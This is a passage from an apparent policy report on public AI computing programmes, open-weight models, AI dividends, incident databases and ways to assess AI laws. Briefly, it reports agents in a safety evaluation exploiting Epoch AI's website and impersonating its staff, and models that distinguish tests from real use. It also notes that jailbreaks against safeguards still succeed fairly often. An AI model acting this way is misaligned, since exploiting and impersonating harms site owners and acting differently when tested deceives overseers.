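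In November the agency proposed that the state own and run CalCompute and let independent researchers use it to test advanced models. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to outside verifiers would fund it. The companies under examination would therefore pay for the equipment, which seems fair. But the surcharge would raise little until many developers were paying verifiers, and it would make each verification slightly more expensive.

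### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers through EuroHPC JU, a joint body with 38 participating states, and allocates time on them. It has chosen 19 sites for AI factories, which are public centres with a supercomputer and staff who help researchers and companies use it. The EU estimates total investment in supercomputers and AI factories from 2021 to 2027 at around €10 billion.

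In January, ten of these factories were waiting for new systems, and six were lending time on older ones until theirs arrived, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). The other three relied on large supercomputers in Germany, Greece and France. Germany's JUPITER was about to enter full use, the Greek machine was being installed and the French one was still on order. The Stuttgart factory's supplier signed its contract only in March (EuroHPC JU, 2026). By November, JUPITER ranked fifth in the world, but the French machine will not arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

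Europe had 30,324 public GPUs running in January, and its supercomputers had served 2,334 projects since December 2021. The older machines, which did most of that work, cost €510 million to buy, or about €219,000 per project. This figure excludes electricity and staff, and it divides the full purchase price among past projects, although the machines will serve more before they retire. Including the newer machines would raise the figure to €527,000, but past projects would then be assigned the cost of computers that had only just opened. The calculation is most useful for tracking one programme over time, and it doesn't measure what the projects achieved.

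The European Court of Auditors' 2024 report on this spending criticised the EU's investment targets as outdated and vague, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. In 2018, the EU had set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment over the following decade. Meeting such a target would show that the money had been spent, but not whether a start-up in Lithuania, for example, could get access to processors.

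Each gigafactory must eventually have three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's strongest AI factory, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The largest AI factories should have about 25,000, so each gigafactory would need 75,000 to 100,000. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and expected four or five candidates, but 77 came forward, commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

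Nobody has started building an EU AI gigafactory. The tender for up to seven sites opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for the larger sites moved first to 3 December and then to 30 December. Bidders for the smaller sites have until February 2027, because governments needed more time to commit their money. Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and hoped that projects would start within a year.

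The EU's plan to build AI gigafactories involves €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from member states. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the EU's maximum contribution to each project. In the first phase, four smaller sites could get €100 million each and three larger ones €200 million each, or €1 billion altogether. The second phase could add €400 million for each smaller site and €800 million for each larger one, or €4 billion altogether. Only the first €1 billion is committed, and the rest depends on an EU budget that governments haven't yet agreed.

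The public will help pay for the EU's AI gigafactories by buying computing time in advance. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU may commit up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. In return, public authorities get a guaranteed share of the computing time. If a site cost €5 billion, including €3 billion for computing equipment, a combined 34% contribution would be €1.02 billion, or about 20% of the total. Companies would have to fund the other 80% and attract customers.

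Europe's AI factories may struggle to find enough customers for model training. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying an investigation by the news site Reporter, says that few European companies want to rent computing to train their own models. Industry experts also object that the tender splits capacity equally between training and running models, when demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for running them.

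### Computing in Britain and India

Britain's AI Research Resource gives computing time to researchers and small companies that apply for it. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million, has 5,448 processors and opened fully in July 2025. A smaller machine in Cambridge began with 1,024 processors. In August 2024 a new government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had announced for the resource, but in January 2025 it promised to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030.

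India owns few of the processors it offers. Private data centres supply them, and the government covers up to 40% of the price for approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies, who pay around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. The scheme originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs and listed about 38,000 by early 2026. It reached that number quickly because it didn't have to build anything, but the public benefits only when approved users rent the processors.

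| Programme | Capacity | Public cost | What had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NAIRR | Equal to about 5,000 H100s in 2024, most of it on a machine about to close | $35 million for operations, $100 million for hubs | Access for about 900 teams |
| California: CalCompute | None | No money in the 2026 budget | A volunteer consortium |
| EU: AI factories | 30,324 GPUs on EuroHPC machines in January 2026 | About €10 billion, including other supercomputers | Time for 2,334 projects, with most new machines still to come |
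| EU: gigafactories | None yet | Up to €10 billion, of which €1 billion of EU money is committed | An open tender |
| UK: AI Research Resource | About 6,500 processors in 2025 | £225 million for the main machine | Two working sites |
| India: subsidised GPUs | About 38,000 in early 2026 | About $1.2 billion for the whole AI programme | Almost four times the original target |

The processor counts are not directly comparable, because an older chip may do a small fraction of a new one's work. India and Britain have done best against their own targets, though Britain's result looks good partly because the government cancelled a bigger plan.

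### Publicly funded models

Access to computing power helps only people who know how to use it, but a state can also pay for a finished model. Apertus, the Swiss model released in September 2025, drew on a programme with more than 20 million francs of funding and over 10 million GPU hours on a public supercomputer. Its makers disclosed more than almost any company does: the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages.

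Apertus took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and a non-profit hosts a free chat version. There is no audited count of regular users. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one laboratory may download a model a hundred times and a popular website only once. Apertus is easier to justify as a research tool, because a university can study how training data shaped its answers, which is impossible with a model whose data is secret.

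In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national models, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The budget was roughly 530 billion won (about $380 million). The government reviews the teams regularly and drops the weakest. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The remaining teams, led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, had all released open weights.

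Few programmes in this comparison have such clear consequences for a publicly funded developer. The target of 95% of the frontier is harder to defend, because a model that meets it in January may be far behind by June without getting any worse, and because the result depends on the choice of tests. The rule that disqualified Naver is also debatable. It makes sense if the aim is to keep model-training skills in the country, but a foreign open model adapted to Korean might serve Korean schools and hospitals better.

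India combined the two instruments by lending a start-up, Sarvam, 4,096 subsidised H100 GPUs to train models for Indian languages. Press reports put the subsidy at nearly 990 million rupees (about $11 million). Sarvam released open versions of two of its models in 2026. It is still a private company, like Korea's teams, so taxpayers share in its success mainly through the models they can use.

### Open weights as a public good

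Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. AI models with open weights come close to this. A clinic in Kenya can run DeepSeek's R1 without asking permission and without leaving less for a clinic in Peru. Each clinic still has to pay for the hardware, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for the largest models.

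China has made releasing open models part of its policy. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models, since free models win foreign users who might not trust a Chinese website with their data. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. This is decent evidence of worldwide interest, though downloads are an imperfect measure of it.

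Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. If Larkspur kept its model on its own servers and learned that criminals were using it against hospitals, it could block them within days. If it had released the weights, the attacks could continue until the hospitals repaired their systems, which takes some hospitals years.

Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by how much it adds to what criminals can already do. If three similar models are already free to download, a fourth adds little danger and may help the people defending hospitals. This argument is convincing for models well behind the frontier but much weaker for the first open model with a new ability. The joint American and British tests of Kimi K3 suggest that open models are getting close to abilities that matter. One compromise is to give defenders early access and publish the weights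 only after they have had time to fix the flaws they find with it. A state that funds a model could make this a condition of the grant. China's draft export controls could also restrict releases, although they seem designed to protect Chinese technology more than foreign hospitals.

### Taxes, shareholdings and dividends

Cheap access to a model does little to compensate someone whose wages fall while the AI company's shares rise. The alternative is to share the money made from AI, which ordinary taxes already do in part.

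In May 2026 California raised its three-year revenue forecast by $16.5 billion, mostly because of taxes on rich residents' gains on shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California's multibillion-dollar budget deficit*. *2026-27 Enacted Budget*, a summary highly critical of the state's spending, puts the increase in the final budget at $18 billion. Divided among 39 million Californians over the three years, this is about $150 each per year. The state used the money to avoid a deficit instead of paying it out. The budget also extended the sales tax to some software, which should raise $450 million in its first year.

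This money is real, but it could disappear if share prices fall, and it goes only to places where rich shareholders pay tax. Several other schemes give the public a stake in companies.

| Scheme | Status | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares | In force | Norwegians, through the state budget |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund, built from oil money | In force | Residents, who got $1,000 each in 2025 |
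| US government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel | Acquired in 2025 | The federal budget |
| "Trump accounts", with $1,000 in American shares for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Enacted in 2025 | The children, from the age of 18 |
| American Equity Fund | Proposed by Sam Altman in 2021 | All American adults |

None of the four enacted schemes was designed to share the gains from AI, although all of them may do so. Under Altman's proposal, which was designed for that purpose, large companies would give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, and the fund would distribute the proceeds. At its offer price of $1.1 trillion, Anthropic would owe $27.5 billion, or about $100 for each American adult. A few dozen companies of various sizes could together provide a useful income. But the tax would dilute other shareholders every year, and companies would have a strong reason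 to move abroad or stay private if that reduced their bill.

Norway's method needs no new tax and works for a country with no AI industry. If its fund held 1.5% of a company worth $1.1 trillion, its stake would be worth about $2,900 per Norwegian. However, the fund has to buy shares at the market price, so it benefits only from later gains. Gains made before a company lists go to its founders, staff and private investors. The United Arab Emirates can share in those earlier gains because it invests state money in AI companies before they list, but it runs a much greater risk of losing that money.

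A state shareholder may also have a conflict of interest. If the British government owned a tenth of Larkspur, a fine or a delayed release would cost the Treasury money. The conflict would be smaller if the shares were held by an independent fund that could not influence regulators and invested in many companies.

### Programmes to get people using AI

China's AI Plus plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Many cities support it with vouchers that small companies can spend on computing. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it is vague about what counts as penetration. A phone with an AI assistant that its owner never uses might count, so China could meet the 70% target without many people benefiting.

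Smaller countries have tried giving people AI tools directly. Estonia's AI Leap began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers. Singapore's 2026 budget offered six months of free access to paid AI tools to citizens who take certain training courses. Tying access to teaching is sensible, since the people who gain least from a free subscription are often those who don't know what to ask. Estonia could test the idea by comparing its pupils' results with those of pupils in similar schools that joined later.

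Governments are also buying AI for their own staff. StateScoop reports that California negotiated a 50% discount on Anthropic's Claude for its agencies. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year. This count and the British audit office's 2024 survey both measure adoption. They don't show whether anyone got a benefit payment sooner. Neither office is known to have audited its country's public computing resource.

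### Whether the money ends up with large companies

The most common objection to these programmes is that they subsidise already rich companies. Nvidia supplies most public processors. Estonia's pupils learn with ChatGPT, and some will presumably pay for it as adults. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists Telefónica, Orange and the bank Santander among the gigafactory bidders.

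The tender lets American cloud companies be main customers of the gigafactories, and exempts the services they sell from some of the rules on European control. Open Future points out that the project was supposed to reduce these companies' dominance. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, had raised the issue of independence in March.

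The Commission can reasonably argue that a half-empty data centre does not help start-ups, and that a large customer can keep the centre solvent until smaller ones arrive. Bidders that rely on a few big customers must also present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting others. Such a plan is easy to write, but the operator will find it hard to turn away a customer that covers half its costs. A firmer rule would reserve a growing share of each site for universities and small companies, and cut the public payments if the operator sold that share to anyone else.

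Commercial users should still have access. The think tank interface warns that limited engagement with the private sector may make the AI factories contribute less to innovation, and it wants the gigafactories to give businesses more flexible access. Subsidising Nvidia may be unavoidable for now, because universities need chips and few other suppliers can provide them. But governments can avoid paying for the same advantage twice, first by funding a company's data centre and then by signing a long contract that is costly to leave.

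### People in countries without an AI industry

National programmes leave out most of the world. NAIRR serves researchers in the United States, California's tax revenue stays in California, and a Brazilian scientist cannot normally apply for time on India's subsidised processors. The countries with the least computing power also tend to have the smallest budgets to buy it.

A government can fairly put its own taxpayers first when it allocates time on a limited stock of processors, since they paid for the processors and each hour given to a foreign user leaves one less for users at home. Taxpayer funding is a weak reason to restrict a finished model, which costs almost nothing to share. Apertus probably does more for speakers of small languages abroad than any of the computing programmes, and Chinese open models do even more for people who need a capable general assistant.

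Open models do less to share the financial gains, because a country that uses them for free still owns no part of the companies that gain from AI. International funds are small. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 to pay for AI in the public interest, started with $400 million, less than a tenth of the cost of one European gigafactory. A larger fund could buy computing time in bulk and share it among poorer countries. It would need a rule for dividing the time and some protection against a supplier's government cutting off access, as the United States did to foreign users of Fable 5.

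## Whether the mechanisms improve outcomes

Disclosure laws, outside tests and public computing programmes are worthwhile only if they make people safer or better off. Nobody has yet shown this for any of the four systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it too early to assess how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices or actual risks. Their review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts and covers evidence up to December 2025, before the Californian and South Korean laws took effect.

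### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that collects reports of harms and near harms, had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. It was at number 1253 at the end of October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025). Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

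Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also look for incidents themselves, which affects the count (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. The additions also included older incidents, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

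The database also covers much more than the frontier safety laws do. In the same batch, 27 incidents were scams and impersonations, 25 were political influence operations, and only 11 involved agents or cybersecurity. A rise in fake celebrity adverts could double the total without being evidence of whether SB 53 works. Incident 1828 happened during a safety evaluation, when agents operated by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Outside testing can therefore cause incidents as well as prevent them.

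The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries in November 2026, over ten times as many. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software compiles the entries from the news, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the monitor applies the label generously. One recent entry is the Norwegian government's decision to restrict new data centres in order to prevent power shortages. The monitor also shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention, so a newspaper could report either a rise or a fall.

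MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity. This helps to distinguish incidents as different in severity as a fake advert and a death, but it still omits incidents that nobody reported.

### Allowing for unreported incidents

Suppose country A records 60 incidents, which is 60% of those that happen, while country B records 10, which is 5%. Dividing the recorded number by the share recorded gives the true total, which is 100 in country A and 200 in country B.

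| | Recorded | Share caught | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 60% | 100 |
| Country B | 10 | 5% | 200 |
| Country A after a new reporting law | 72 | 90% | 80 |

Country A looks six times as dangerous as B in the records but has half as many real incidents. The last row shows how a successful law might reduce real incidents in A by 20% while recorded ones rise by 20%, because the country now records a larger share of them. An assessor who looked only at the records would wrongly conclude that the law had increased incidents.

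Totals also need to be adjusted for use. If B has four times as many AI users as A, its original rate per user is half of A's, and the ranking reverses again.

Nobody knows what share of incidents is caught, and when that share is low, a small error in it changes the estimated total a lot. If B catches 4%, its total is 250, but if it catches 10%, its total is 100, the same as A's. Epidemiologists estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose journalists in a country find 40 incidents, insurers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The journalists found 12 of the insurers' 30, or 40%, so if the lists are independent, the true total is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. However, serious incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

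Regulators could make this calculation possible by publishing how many of the incidents reported to them had already been in the press. California's Office of Emergency Services could include that figure in the anonymised summaries it must publish each year from 2027. The definition of an incident would have to stay the same from year to year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses near-miss reports and voluntary channels as design choices. Both can add many records without any increase in harm.

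### How well safeguards are known to work

Another way to judge these laws is by whether the safeguards they encourage work. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks designed to get around safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still relatively often. One public project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Filters that block harmful questions and answers reduce misuse considerably, but some attacks get past them.

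Most of this evidence comes from tests. The review found little on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI in practice, and companies differ widely in what they share about their safeguards. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good results before release less reassuring. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but hardly anyone outside the companies has checked whether they comply with them.

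Even if Larkspur's filter blocked 95 of 100 harmful requests in laboratory tests, the hospital would not know how many break-ins the filter prevented. Criminals can rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking steps or switch to an open model with no filter.

### Who uses AI and who gains from it

Microsoft estimates in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the March rate at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore, 47.8% in France and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. Microsoft derives these figures from activity on its own products, not from a survey, and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age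 adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Stanford HAI puts "population-level adoption" close to 53%, three times Microsoft's figure. If that meant 53% of the world's population, it would be more than four billion people. The two sources probably cover different populations and differ in how much use they count as adoption, so an assessor should use one source throughout.

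France is subject to the AI Act and is well ahead of the United States in AI use, which counts against the claim that strict rules stop people from using AI but doesn't show that European policy increased use. Singapore's offer of free AI tools in its 2026 budget can't explain much of that country's lead, because Fudan University reports that the AI Index, which covers 2025, already put its rate at 61%. Income and internet access are likelier explanations. Bengio and colleagues think that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

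Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) provides the best comparison of public trust in AI regulation. The survey covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries and several thousand more in the United States. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI well, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The EU's lead over the United States and China is consistent with strict rules increasing trust, but people may have been expressing their general opinion of each power.

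When people are asked about their own governments, the results are less favourable to strict law. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their governments to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more sceptical. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that attitudes to AI had changed little since 2023, so the laws passed since then have had no obvious effect on opinion. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success, because people can trust a regulator that does nothing.

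The evidence on jobs comes mostly from a few rich countries. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes American payroll data in which young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, while older workers' employment held steady or grew. In the original study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records covering millions of workers and initially estimated a 13% relative fall for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. Other researchers found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022, which seems early for AI to be the only cause.

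In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no average effect on pay or hours larger than about 1%. Both results can be true, since a firm may stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's hours. None of these studies tests whether a government programme protected workers or helped them benefit.

Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they paid for it, a consumer surplus of roughly $640 per adult. But a lawyer who drafts contracts with AI all day may account for as much of that surplus as dozens of occasional users. Without a breakdown by income, the total cannot show whether the gains are widely shared.

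### Why cause is hard to prove

Suppose the EU's Code of Practice leads Larkspur to add a safeguard that prevents a fifth of attacks on hospitals. Larkspur sells the same model everywhere, so attacks fall by a fifth in both France and Brazil. Someone who compared the two countries would find no difference in the decline and might conclude that the law had failed. Because a few developers serve most of the world, the comparison people are most likely to make, between countries with and without a law, can miss the law's effect.

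The leading companies are also accountable under several systems at once. The Future of Life Institute reports that five of them updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Either set of rules could have prompted the changes, and so could customer pressure or the companies' own alarm at what their models could do.

Severe accidents are also rare, and the rules are only months old. Suppose a country averages two serious AI accidents a year and passes a law that has no effect. If accidents happen independently, there is still a 41% chance that the next year will bring one or none, and a minister could easily claim credit for the drop. It would take a very large fall in accidents, or many years of counts, to distinguish a law's effect from chance, and after that many years the models would be completely different.

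### Why Mistral comes last

Mistral, the only EU company in the AI Safety Index, came last with 0.33. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance", given the EU's lead in regulation. One company's score is not enough to show that strict law does nothing for safety.

However, the AI Act covers both Anthropic, which came first, and Mistral, so the law alone cannot explain the gap between them.

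| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Timing: nobody could enforce the rules before August 2026 | Mistral's score rises once the Commission starts enforcing them |
| Thresholds: its models are too small for the strictest duties | It publishes a framework when it trains a larger model |
| Resources: it is smaller than its American rivals | Other small companies do badly, and Mistral improves as it grows |
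| Criteria: the index rewards public documents and survey answers | Mistral does better when the index tests its models directly |
| Confidentiality: it reports to the AI Office in private | The AI Office has a framework that the public cannot see |
| Priorities: its managers care less about severe risks | It does little until somebody makes it |

Timing must explain part of the difference between Mistral and its rivals, especially since the Act gives older models a grace period. But the rivals faced the same European deadline and had already updated their frameworks. American companies also had to consider the Californian law, which may account for some of the difference.

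The threshold explanation looks weak. Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The estimate is uncertain, but Mistral also signed the Code of Practice, including its safety chapter.

Resources don't explain much either. xAI is far richer and scored only 0.65. Mistral fell 37 points on Stanford's transparency index in a year when it raised €1.7 billion, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

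Mistral probably lost some points under the index's criteria because it did not answer the survey. The criteria can't fully explain its low grades, since it also did badly on safety benchmarks, which test how its models behave. Its only grade above an F was for information sharing, where signing the EU's Code counts in a company's favour.

The remaining explanations are confidentiality and priorities. The institute reports that Mistral's leaders play down severe risks and sometimes dismiss them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it. It seems most likely that Mistral lacked interest at a time when nobody could penalise it. The AI Office could test the confidentiality explanation without revealing any secrets by confirming whether Mistral has submitted a framework.

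### Comparisons that would be more convincing

Because SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to follow a published safety framework, researchers can estimate the law's effect by comparing them with smaller frontier developers. Suppose that after January 2026 the large developers lengthened their hacking tests from four days to nine, while those below the revenue threshold went from four days to six. The smaller companies' extra two days would presumably have happened without the law, so its effect would be (9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the law, which is hard to defend when each contains only a handful of companies.

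Researchers could also compare one company's conduct in different markets. Testers in Paris and Dallas could ask Larkspur's chatbot the same dangerous questions on the same day. The company's culture and wealth would be the same in both places, so a difference in the answers would be good evidence that local rules matter. If the answers were the same, the EU's law might have had no effect, or Larkspur might be following it everywhere.

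The known cases of companies treating markets differently mostly concern whether a product is available. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. This case doesn't show whether Europeans became any safer as a result.

American states often adopt similar laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that already have a law with those that don't. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used this method in 2011 to study laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has been stolen, one of the closest parallels to AI incident reporting. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by 6.1% on average, a real but small effect.

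The method works for data breaches because each victim lives in a particular state, but it works poorly for frontier models because a framework that Larkspur writes for California also protects people in Ohio. New York's law, which starts in January 2027, will therefore add little to the comparison. State rules on how people use AI, such as limits on chatbots for children, would be much easier to study. No published study appears to have applied any of these designs to the AI Act, SB 53 or China's filing rules yet.

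### What disclosure achieved in other fields

Studies from other industries show that mandatory disclosure can improve outcomes. In the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to start reporting contaminants to their customers, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports reduced violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44%.

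Since 2010, American listed companies that own mines have had to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports, even though a government website already published the same records. Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with mines that other companies owned. They found that injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. Showing investors information that was already public was apparently enough to change how companies ran their mines. Publicly traded AI developers might respond to a similar requirement in the same way.

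But AI lacks the agreed measure of failure that both industries had. A water sample either breaks the limit or doesn't, and a broken leg means the same thing in every mine. Larkspur's hacking score of 48 has no such fixed meaning. The results apply best to simple facts, such as how long a company tested a model, whether an outsider repeated the tests and how many incidents the company reported.

American factories that had to disclose their toxic emissions reported releasing about half as much in 1999 as in 1988. When de Marchi and Hamilton compared these reports with readings from government air monitors, they found that the monitors did not always show the large drops companies had reported. The same concern applies to AI, where companies also measure themselves and outsiders have few independent ways to check the results.

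Hospital death rates are the best warning about publishing a single score. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, and within three years the rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen by 41%. But deaths fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which did not publish its rates. Dranove and colleagues later compared New York and Pennsylvania, which also published results, with other states. They found that surgeons had shifted towards operating on healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse. AI developers could similarly favour whatever improves their published score.

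An AI law passed after a terrible year, as such laws often are, will tend to look successful even if it has no effect, because harm is likely to fall anyway. This can mislead even a careful study. In 2003 Jin and Leslie attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning to restaurant grades in Los Angeles, and the grades became famous as a success. In 2019 Ho and colleagues showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California just before the grades began. Admissions then fell by as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

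### New York City's hiring audits

All these effects depend on companies obeying the rule. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law also requires.

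The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. In 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 apparent breaches.

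The low compliance is only partly relevant to frontier AI, because there are few large developers, all of them are well known, and a journalist can check in minutes whether one has published a safety framework. The problem of companies deciding for themselves whether a rule applies is much more relevant. For example, the exception for similar models in the EU's Code depends on the same kind of judgement.

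New York's department also waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The hospital's patients likewise would not know from a cancelled operation which company's model the criminals had used.
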